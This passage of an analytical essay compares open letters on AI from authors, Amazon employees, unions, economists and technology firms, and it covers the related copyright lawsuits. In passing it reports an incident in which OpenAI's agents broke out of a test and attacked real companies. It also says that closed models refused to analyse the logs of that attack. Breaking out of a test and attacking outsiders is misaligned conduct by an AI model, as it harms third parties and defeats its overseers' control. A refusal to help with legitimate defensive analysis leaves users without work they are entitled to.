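But Basharzad's main argument relies on today's employment figures, which cannot refute the signers' claim about what AI may do as it becomes radically more powerful. He also misquotes their last sentence, leaving out the call to understand the economics of AI, which fits his own complaint about thin evidence. Cochrane, who did address that call, thought economists were already producing more than enough papers about AI and asked what market failure was holding the research back. One answer is that companies own much of the useful data and have little reason to share it with outsiders.

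The historical comparisons are also less reassuring than the critics suggest. Cochrane's favourite example is the British textile industry, where automated looms brought cheap clothes and many new jobs, but he acknowledges that skilled weavers lost wages. Good unemployment and retraining schemes are meant to help people in their position, but they have to be in place by the time those people need them.

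A reader who replied to McAfee doubted that politicians would react in time, because Congress had done nothing about social media's harm to children after more than a decade. The day after the statement came out, Guggenheim reported that many senior Democrats privately saw no advantage in proposing a law on frontier AI before the next Congress.

Politics moves slowly, which also supports the complaint that the statement came too late. If Korinek is right that societies have only a few years, economists who had been calling for research since 2015 might have been expected to have a plan. The statement would have been more useful with even a short list attached of data to collect and laws to draft, which signers could choose whether to endorse.

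McAfee rewrote the statement to show what he would have signed. He kept the call to "act now" to understand the economics of AI, removed the language about steering, and asked for "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to AI's challenges. He meant these capabilities as an alternative to building institutions in advance. But a government can respond quickly to job losses only if it already has current data, a working benefits system and trained staff.

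## Letters from workers and creators

"We Must Act Now", a letter signed by economists, is about what AI may do to jobs in the future. Novelists, actors and warehouse staff have written letters about what they say is already happening to them. They complain that AI companies have copied their books without asking, or that their employer is cutting staff while spending billions on data centres.

The creators' best argument doesn't depend on predicting how AI will affect jobs. A company copies a novelist's books, trains a model on them, and sells access to customers who can use it to write more books for the same readers. The company has taken something of value even if the novelist's sales haven't fallen yet, and doubting that AI will reduce employment is no reason to doubt that the copying took place. Reassuring national employment figures are also little evidence that creators are unharmed,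 because there are so few novelists and voice actors that the figures would barely move if all of them lost half their income.

Economists mostly asked for research and new institutions. Workers and creators asked for consent before anyone uses their work, payment when someone does, a say in how their employers use AI, and limits on replacing people with it. Companies could grant most of these requests immediately, and outsiders could check whether they had.

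### The Authors Guild letter

On 18 July 2023 the Authors Guild, the main professional organisation for American writers, published a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Stability AI, IBM and Microsoft. Kirkus Reviews quotes the letter's complaint about "the inherent injustice in exploiting our works as part of your AI systems". The signers pointed out that the companies were spending billions of dollars on AI and said it was only fair for writers to get some of it.

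In its announcement, the Authors Guild (2023) asked the companies to do three things:

- get permission before using copyrighted material in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound;
- pay writers for past and continuing use of their works in these systems;
- pay writers when AI output draws on their works, "regardless of whether the outputs infringe upon current laws".

The demand about output is the boldest, because it asks companies to pay for something the law may let them do for nothing.

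More than 9,000 authors had signed the Authors Guild's letter by the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9,000 authors rebuke AI companies* (2023). By the end of September, the guild counted over 15,000 writers and supporters among the signatories, including Margaret Atwood, Dan Brown and Jonathan Franzen.

The guild said that full-time writers had a median income from writing of $23,330 in 2022, and that authors' incomes had fallen by 40 per cent over more than a decade. ChatGPT came out at the end of that period, so AI can't have caused the fall. But few writers have any income to spare, which is why they are so afraid of machine-written books flooding the market.

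The guild proposed a collective licence because no company would negotiate with thousands of novelists one at a time. One organisation would agree fees with AI companies on authors' behalf and share out the money. The licence would cover past uses, and future uses only if the author opted in. The guild also raised the idea of an antitrust exemption with senators, presumably because writers who set a price together might break competition law.

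### What the courts have done about it

A letter can't compel anyone to pay, and by that autumn the guild was suing OpenAI alongside novelists such as George R. R. Martin. Most American cases of this kind depend on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copying has a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

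Anthropic made the largest payment so far. Judge William Alsup had ruled that AI companies could train on legally bought books but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then settled, and a court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) puts the award at about $3,000 per work. That is roughly seven weeks' income at the guild's median, before the author shares it with the publisher. Some authors objected that the law allows up to $150,000 per work, but the court thought a multibillion-dollar verdict might not survive a challenge. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

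The settlement is a smaller victory for the letter's signers than the sum suggests. Anthropic is paying for having downloaded and copied books from the two pirate libraries. It says that none of those files went into the models it released, although the headline of the Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) refers to books "used to train Claude". Authors gave up only claims about the company's past acquisition and copying, so they can still sue over what its models produce. Under Alsup's ruling, though, a company that buys one copy of each book does not have to ask the author or pay anything more.

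On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit sided with the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters, against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a legal search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and found that Ross had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had copied the summaries for a very similar purpose.

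Novelists would like to apply the same reasoning to chatbots, but it fits less well because people use chatbots for many things besides reading fiction. The court also explicitly said that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes.

Judge Sidney Stein in New York is now considering claims like the guild's in a group of cases against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told him that a market for training licences already exists, so companies that train without a licence deprive owners of fees. That argument is slightly circular, since owners lose a fee only if the law entitles them to one. CCIA, the technology companies' association, argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that training is fair use. Creators are suing without waiting for a ruling. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories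 from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

### The Statement on AI Training

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, resigned as an executive at Stability AI in 2023 because the company trained on creative work without paying for it. On 22 October 2024 he published a one-sentence statement for other creators to sign. It says that the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI is "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind ..." and "must not be permitted".

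The statement had 10,000 signatures at launch and soon more than 25,000, according to Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI*. Publishers Weekly later reported nearly 50,000. The signatories include Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, Thom Yorke of Radiohead, the actor Kevin Bacon and the novelist James Patterson.

Newton-Rex's sentence names no addressee. The Authors Guild (2024), which helped to collect signatures, described it as a message to regulators around the world, and "must not be permitted" makes sense only if addressed to someone with the power to forbid. In 2023 the guild had asked companies to get permission and pay for works, and fifteen months later creators were asking for a prohibition. This prohibition is much milder than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, because a company that bought licences could still train any model it liked.

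American law is still far from what the signers want. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) cites a May 2025 report in which the US Copyright Office said that some training may be fair use and some may not. Politicians have been more willing to protect faces and voices. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*, the president's plan includes a request that Congress pass laws against the unauthorised commercial use of AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness. Such laws would help an actor whose replica appears in an advertisement, but not a songwriter whose catalogue is in a training set.

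Licences also pay creators for past work without protecting them from being replaced, a limit that the signers rarely discuss. An illustrator who gets a fair fee for old pictures may still lose next year's commissions to the model trained on them.

### Amazon employees write to their chief executive

In late November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees published a letter to their chief executive, Andy Jassy, and his senior team. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the group behind it, has since listed 1,235 employees and 4,034 outside supporters. The employees give only their job titles, probably for fear of reprisals. They include principal engineers, delivery drivers and a bakery supervisor at Whole Foods.

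In an open letter, Amazon employees object to an "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach to AI development". They demand that Amazon power all its data centres with additional, local renewable energy, and that it not supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. They also demand working groups of non-managers with a real say over whether and how their departments use AI, and over any layoffs that result.

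The signers at Amazon trace three concerns to the company's plan to spend $150 billion on data centres. They say this spending raises emissions, leaves little for employees' careers and gives more power to a few companies and an "increasingly authoritarian government". They also complain that managers order them to build AI tools nobody needs and expect more output in less time. Some employees told The Seattle Times (2026) that their daily work amounts to training the AI.

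An Amazon spokesman told Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, that the claim that the company had abandoned its climate commitments was "categorically false", and pointed to its investments in nuclear and renewable energy. By the signers' figures, however, Amazon's emissions have risen by about a third since 2019. The signers would have a weaker case if they claimed to speak for the workforce, because Amazon employs about 1.53 million people and fewer than one in a thousand signed.

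Amazon had announced 14,000 job cuts the month before the letter, and in January 2026 it announced 16,000 more. Nickelsburg (2026), in *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force*, reports that Amazon blamed bureaucracy and over-hiring during the pandemic, while experts thought it wanted to free up money for data centres. If the experts are right, people can lose their jobs because of AI before it can do those jobs, since spending on AI competes with wages for the same budget. Steering AI towards complementing workers, as some economists want, would then do little to help those employees, because AI had not taken over their jobs.

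### Unions turn to contracts and to Congress

Unions can also bargain over AI. In 2023 the Hollywood actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a contract that requires studios to get actors' consent and pay them before using AI to replicate them. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, has called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). He has some evidence for that, since his members won consent and payment within months of the Authors Guild's request for the same things, which AI companies have still not granted to writers in general.

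A contract covers only people who have a union and an employer to bargain with, so unions have also appealed to politicians. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 American unions with nearly 15 million members, published principles against AI surveillance and unjust layoffs (SHRM, *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI*). In 2026 the federation signed a letter to Congress with the teachers' and communications workers' unions, the Future of Life Institute and many campaign groups. They told Congress that it "has a responsibility to act now", in a letter the Economic Policy Institute published.

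*Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (Axios, 2026) reports that Teamsters president Sean O'Brien, whose union represents many drivers, has called for a federal rule requiring a human safety driver in every robotaxi. Such a rule would protect jobs but remove most of the savings from building a driverless taxi.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute brought unions and AI-safety campaigners together at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in late January 2026. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 guests attended and did not know who else was coming until they walked in. They included church leaders, trade unionists, and supporters of both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. The institute published the resulting statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, on 4 March.

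The SAG-AFTRA and American Federation of Teachers unions signed as organisations, as did the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, ControlAI and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The Tech Institute is a separate body from the AFL-CIO, and the Future of Life Institute had to correct its initial statement to reporters that the AFL-CIO itself had signed. Newton-Rex and the economist Daron Acemoglu signed as individuals, Acemoglu four months before he signed "We Must Act Now".

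*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has 33 principles. The table gives the main ones, with the kind of harm each is meant to prevent.

| Demand | Main ground |
|---|---|
| No superintelligence before scientific consensus that it can be safe, and strong public buy-in | Loss of control |
| Off-switches for powerful systems | Loss of control |
| No systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown | Loss of control |
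| Independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems | Loss of control |
| No AI monopolies, and no bailouts for AI companies | Economic harm |
| Broad sharing of the prosperity that AI creates | Economic harm |
| Democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and society | Both |
| Safety tests for chatbots before release; no emotional exploitation of children | Harm to users |
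| Labels on AI-generated content; no legal personhood for AI | Deception and human status |
| Power to delete personal data from training sets | Privacy |
| Legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for some executives | Several, including catastrophe and harm to children |

About seven of the 33 principles concern loss of control, and four or five concern economic harm. Most of the others are about children, families, honesty, privacy and liability. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people in most jobs, yet none of the principles mentions wages, layoffs, trade unions or copyright. A company could follow every principle and still lay off half its staff, provided it shared the proceeds "broadly", a term whose meaning is unclear.

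The unions therefore signed a text that serves the safety campaigners better than it serves them. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft it. She told Nguyen that teachers alone could put only so much pressure on lawmakers, but could make them nervous by joining with other unions, churches and some conservatives. In return, the safety groups gained allies with millions of members, though The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

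Having a common opponent helped the participants agree. The institute had invited the industry's leaders to Asilomar in 2017, but this time it deliberately invited nobody from the companies. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, said that corporate interests tend to dominate any room they are in. With the companies absent, 94 per cent of those present supported even the least popular principle.

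Vague wording helped at least as much. According to Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), signatories of the version the institute issued agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, and the institute wrote the preamble itself. Progressive Democrats and evangelical conservatives can both support shared prosperity as long as the text doesn't mention a tax. The coalition has not yet had to choose between its members' priorities, but a bill would force it to. For example, a ban on superintelligence would not protect call-centre jobs from the systems that companies already sell.

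The organisers also have a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 80 per cent preferred their vision of AI and 10 per cent the alternative. The wording of the question favoured this result. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* shows that the organisers' option combined human control with protection for children, privacy and relationships, while the other offered fast progress, few heavy rules and trust in markets. The 73 per cent support among Trump voters is more telling, because Trump opposes robust regulation of AI.

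### Are they only defending their incomes?

Workers affected by AI know things firsthand that experts have to find out. An Amazon engineer can say whether AI tools save time or just add to the work, while an economist has to find data or ask the engineer. But the engineer can't tell from one office whether AI is destroying jobs across the country.

Workers and creators who sign letters can also refuse to work or go to court, while an economist who signs one can only hope that someone acts on it. Three authors sued Anthropic, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A strike would give writers less leverage over AI companies, which don't employ them and already have their books.

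The people who signed these letters have a financial interest in them, and critics usually object that they are protecting their incomes at the public's expense. The companies that want free training data have a financial interest too. Such an interest is a good reason to check a claim but doesn't make it unsound, and the signatories' central claim, that companies copied books without permission, has held up well.

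The objection is harder to answer when it comes from other writers. The Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, criticised the Ross ruling in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) and has since opposed the theory of market dilution in the OpenAI cases. Under that theory, large numbers of AI-written books could count as harm to human authors even if none of the books copied their work. Kang (2026) replies in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that authors build on existing works too, and that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". If the theory were applied to human authors, a crime writer might one day have to defend a novel because too many similar ones were on sale.

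Demands for consent and payment hold up fairly well against this objection, since they would have AI companies deal with writers much as publishers do. Limits on replacement are harder to defend. If a robotaxi is as safe without a human in it, requiring a safety driver makes every passenger pay for wages that add no safety. The Teamsters would then need to show that this is a better way to look after drivers than paying them directly while they find other work.

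## Letters that reject the others' premises

Some of the sharpest critics of the 2023 pause letter also wanted governments to rein in AI companies, but they objected to its description of the danger as future machines that might outnumber and replace people. That summer a British computing society went further and denied that AI threatens humanity's existence. In July 2026 a group of technology companies challenged another common assumption, that powerful AI is safest when only a few companies hold it.

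### Harms that are already happening

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Within days of the letter's release, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed its sensible recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media.

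They wrote that companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, that synthetic media were endangering the supply of reliable information, and that power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They traced the talk of "powerful digital minds" to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future, and objected that it left out people whom AI systems were already hurting. Their examples included immigrants who face automated border controls and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbot output. They wanted these people to have a say in decisions about AI, which they thought executives and academics should not make alone.

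Their best argument is that if people talk about an AI system as a mind with its own intentions, they may blame it for a harm that somebody at a company chose to risk. Gebru and colleagues wrote that accountability lies with the builders, not the "artifacts". This applies even to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, which people usually describe as an escape, because OpenAI's staff designed the test and gave the agents their tools.

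The statement therefore called for regulators to make companies label synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products generate. None of these rules depends on a forecast of how capable AI will become, so a government could have started on them in 2023.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said the pause letter left out the likely dominance of Google and Microsoft, the threat to creative workers and the companies' exaggerated claims for their products. Existing law already covered some of this, since the Federal Trade Commission had warned AI companies about false claims the month before the letter. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their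 research*).

Gebru and colleagues overstated one charge when they wrote that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter's signers had worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and had asked for legal liability and watermarks. The dismissal of "hypothetical risks" in Gebru and colleagues' statement has also held up less well than its demands. An AI system has since broken out of a test and attacked real companies, though that is far short of ending humanity.

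### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Myers West said that the focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, set out the reasoning behind this claim in Undark after the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023. He accepted that people could in theory attend to both kinds of danger, but said that "in practice, money and attention are finite". He pointed out that the statement's signers had asked for extinction risk to be a "priority", which means putting it ahead of something else.

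Calo also thought that addressing the distant danger of extinction would cost the companies far less than reversing AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment. He expected this work to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer scientists.

Other influential people agreed that AI catastrophe was getting too much attention. *Nature*'s editors urged readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday, in an editorial to which *Big bang, low bar* is a reply. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The committee considered catastrophe less likely but did not rule it out.

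*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction fed the hype and investment around AI. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the money and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. The paper allows that warnings could distract people somewhat if they were very abstract, dealt only with systems that do not exist yet and explicitly played down current harms. The 2023 extinction statement is abstract, but its signers did not play down anything else.

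Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

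Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If the distraction argument is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the differences Hoes and Gilardi found.

| Study | Participants | Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
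|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| May 2024 | The same | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| June 2024 | The same | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| June 2024 | The same | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
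| June 2024 | The same | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The researchers applied the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. Six of the seven differences are increases, mostly too small to be meaningful. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in May, as expected if the distraction argument is right. It only just missed significance, but the larger June study found no such fall.

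The extinction headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both February and June, but participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes concluded, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

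This is good evidence about ordinary readers, but it has limits. The participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and they read five headlines rather than years of news coverage. The experiments also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have made warnings of catastrophe more gripping.

Calo's argument, however, was mostly about institutions. A survey participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for only one hearing has to pick a subject, and a foundation can spend a grant only once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this reservation about the experiments and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms. Newspapers may also behave differently from their readers. Hoes and Gilardi themselves cite research finding that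 alarmist coverage of AI often raises existential themes. A fair test of Calo's argument would count hearings, grants and news stories before and after the 2023 letters.

The few relevant cases are mixed. The Lords committee heard the warnings and prioritized other issues. The Center for AI Safety backed two of the AI Now Institute's proposals soon after publishing its extinction statement, so in that case the warning brought some extra support for addressing present harms. The argument is most plausible for research funding, where money is limited, and researchers on the two sides disagree about who has been getting it.

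### Why the two camps don't get on

People in AI often call those who work on present harms the "ethics" camp and those who work on loss of control the "safety" camp. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that this division is partly a matter of identity. People come to identify with one side, adopt its opinions as a package and stop trusting the other side's motives. Political scientists call this ideological sorting. One harmful effect is the loss of what the paper calls "surprising validators", people whose support for an idea is persuasive because nobody expected it.

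Some evidence for this is that both camps think competition makes companies careless, and both want stronger regulation, often through the same measures. Gebru and colleagues quoted with approval the pause letter's line that unelected tech leaders should not make such decisions. But according to Bristow and colleagues, critics of the safety camp have called its worries a fetish and pseudo-religious, while some in that camp have dismissed concerns about bias as "pet issues".

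The ethics and safety camps also have little contact with each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed the network of researchers behind more than 6,000 papers and found that links were mostly within each field, with only fragile connections between the two. The camps also trained in different subjects. Much of the ethics camp's work grew out of critical theory and the social study of science, while much of the safety camp's grew out of older problems in control theory. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) asks whether some of the tension comes more from these inherited habits than from disagreement about values, and suggests that anthropologists study the question.

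Identity probably explains the two sides' hostility better than their disagreement. Bristow and colleagues say one root difference is how likely each side thinks people are to lose control of AI. Someone who puts that chance near zero has good reason to spend the money on present harms, and someone who puts it at one in ten has good reason not to, even if the two get on well. The two camps also differ in values. The safety camp tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while the ethics camp gives more weight to people who are already badly off.

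### "A force for good"

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, invited people to sign a three-sentence letter that began "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". BCS's sign-up page, *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, was addressed to the UK government and industry. The signers expected AI to be a transformative force for good if people made the critical decisions about it well. They wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards, with a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation". Britain was due to host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn.

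More than 1,370 people signed, including Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information; Anne-Marie Imafidon, who runs a charity for girls in science; and Scott Cadzow, who chaired a European standards group on securing AI. The BBC headline *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* described the signatories as experts, though anyone could add a name through the website.

The optimists' case is stronger than their opening sentence. Patients trust surgeons largely because surgeons are trained and licensed and can be struck off. BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, similarly wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to build AI under standards that other countries recognise. BCS also thought a pause would fail because some countries and organisations would ignore it. People who expect a disaster may miss benefits, such as by refusing a medical tool that would have caught their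 cancer.

The signers gave no argument for the claim that AI is not an existential threat. They could have said that extinction was very unlikely, as many researchers believe, but a flat denial requires much more evidence. The claim also fits poorly with the second half of the sentence, which says that AI will be a force for good only if people make the right decisions. If that is true, readers need to know how bad the wrong decisions could be.

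BCS's approach to regulation also has a gap, because the society wants governments to regulate how people use AI and not the technology itself. That works for a biased recruitment tool, which does no harm until an employer uses it, but OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies during a test, before the model's release. Professional standards might have helped there, because somebody designed the test badly.

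### "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, became a political problem on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the most capable models in the world. In *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Washington was debating whether to restrict such models, and that a White House adviser had accused Moonshot of copying an American model. Eight days after the release, Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter, signed by 25 organisations, that does not mention China.

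Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which grew from a movement of the 1980s into the basis of most of the internet. It argues that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and that competition spreads the gains. Customers also keep control. A hospital, for example, could run an open model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the product.

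On safety, the signers admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. But they argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Hugging Face's recent experience supported their argument. When it tried to analyse the logs of the attack by OpenAI's agents, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The company instead used open models that it could run itself.

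The signers ask American policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and want the government to address unlawful copying with targeted laws. As of October 2026 the United States had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes procurement bans and other narrower measures.

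The comparison with open-source software is weaker than the signers suggest. Programmers can read source code and find the faulty line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Outsiders can still usefully test and modify an open model, but they can also strip out its safeguards. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor, points out a second difference in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026). Volunteers can write software by giving only their time, while training a large model takes expensive hardware and energy, so somebody has to pay for each new open model.

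### Anthropic's refusal and everyone's interests

OpenAI and Google joined the list over the first weekend, and the August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 273 names, including Amazon and SpaceX. Many signers warn that AI could end up "in the hands of a few providers". Gebru and colleagues share this fear, but the signers include both of the companies that Myers West expected to dominate the market.

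Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) calls Anthropic the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Dario Amodei explained why in an Anthropic statement on 27 July, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because those who want to misuse AI are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

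Amodei objected to the signers' safety claims, which assume that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. His disagreement with the signers is therefore smaller than the publicity suggested, and they never say whether they would consider a required safety test a premature restriction.

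A company's business is a fair guide to its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheaper open models undercut it on price. Amodei wrote that protection from competition had never been his goal, but his proposals on chips and distillation would also hold back some of his cheapest rivals. Artzi says academics like him support open models because their research depends on them, and discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind.

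In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi accuses the signers other than Google and OpenAI of wanting AI models to become cheap commodities but not wanting the same for their own products, which customers use alongside the models. He quotes a joke about looking forward to an open-source Windows from Microsoft. Google and OpenAI do not fit this pattern, since they mostly sell closed models themselves. He thinks they signed because they lost nothing by signing and it put them on the popular side.

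### Can a company support both July letters?

OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" days later. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Sam Altman as trying to be on both sides. Meta was among the original 25 signers, and its chief scientist signed the employees' statement four days later.

The two requests are compatible as written, because one concerns who may have a model and the other how fast new models arrive. The companies ask the government not to restrict open models prematurely, and the employees ask it to develop tools, which it might never use, for slowing automated AI research. In its endorsement, which thezvi reprinted, OpenAI says it hopes to develop the pacing tools alongside "the open-source community".

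Open models would become a problem if they reached the frontier and stayed there. The employees are worried about AI that can do AI research. If a company published the weights of such a model, anyone with enough chips could use copies of it to develop a successor, and inspectors would have to find those chips without the developer's help. Huang has said the world needs "frontier open models", which is hard to reconcile with pacing unless inspectors can monitor every large data centre.

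The employees wanted to build on existing work to monitor new frontier models, but in August *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the US administration would leave open models out of its voluntary reviews. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specifies that the exemption is for open-weight models made by US companies.

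Someone can therefore consistently support both letters if they want open models to stay some way behind the frontier, or if they would accept restrictions once models can automate research. The word "premature" is compatible with the second view. OpenAI could show that it holds one of these positions by naming the capability at which it would oppose publishing a model's weights.

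## How economic and catastrophic-risk letters differ in aim and audience

Economists published "We Must Act Now" on 13 July 2026, and employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" fifteen days later. A government could do everything the economists wanted without doing anything the employees asked for, although both groups expected AI to become far more powerful and wanted preparations to begin before anyone could be sure of the danger. "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation," Anton Korinek said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release, and Dawn Song later defended pacing tools on much the same grounds.

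### The July statements side by side

| | We Must Act Now | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Large-scale job displacement | AI that improves faster than people can understand or control it |
| Capability assumed | AI that is "radically more powerful" within ten years | AI that can automate AI research, which leading companies think may be close |
| Demand | Research on the economics of transformative AI; incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer it | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing |
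| Addressee | Economists, policymakers and technology leaders | The US government |
| Trigger for action | None; work should start now | None for building the tools; a later decision, on unstated criteria, for using them |
| Who would bear the cost | Taxpayers, and companies subject to any new taxes or rules | Taxpayers at first; AI companies, their investors and their customers if a government used the tools |
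| Authority behind the signatures | Expertise in economics, including sixteen Nobel laureates | Firsthand knowledge of the most capable models |

The employees had a narrower capability in mind than the economists, and they expected it sooner. They were worried that AI would automate their own job, AI research. The economists' warning about jobs could prove right if AI becomes much more powerful over a decade, even if it never learns to do research. Alex Cloud of Anthropic described how the work had changed in a comment that akrolsmir saved. A year earlier, Cloud wrote code and asked Claude for suggestions, but now Cloud gives high-level instructions and Claude runs the experiments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI added that many experts think AI could begin improving itself explosively within two years.

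Neither group says who should pay. Building pacing tools would be cheap by government standards, but using them would delay products and cut sales, and the signers would bear some of the loss. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, which would make some of their staff billionaires. A slowdown could reduce the value of those shares, unless it also kept out new competitors. The economists' demands would cost most of them very little, and some would get research grants.

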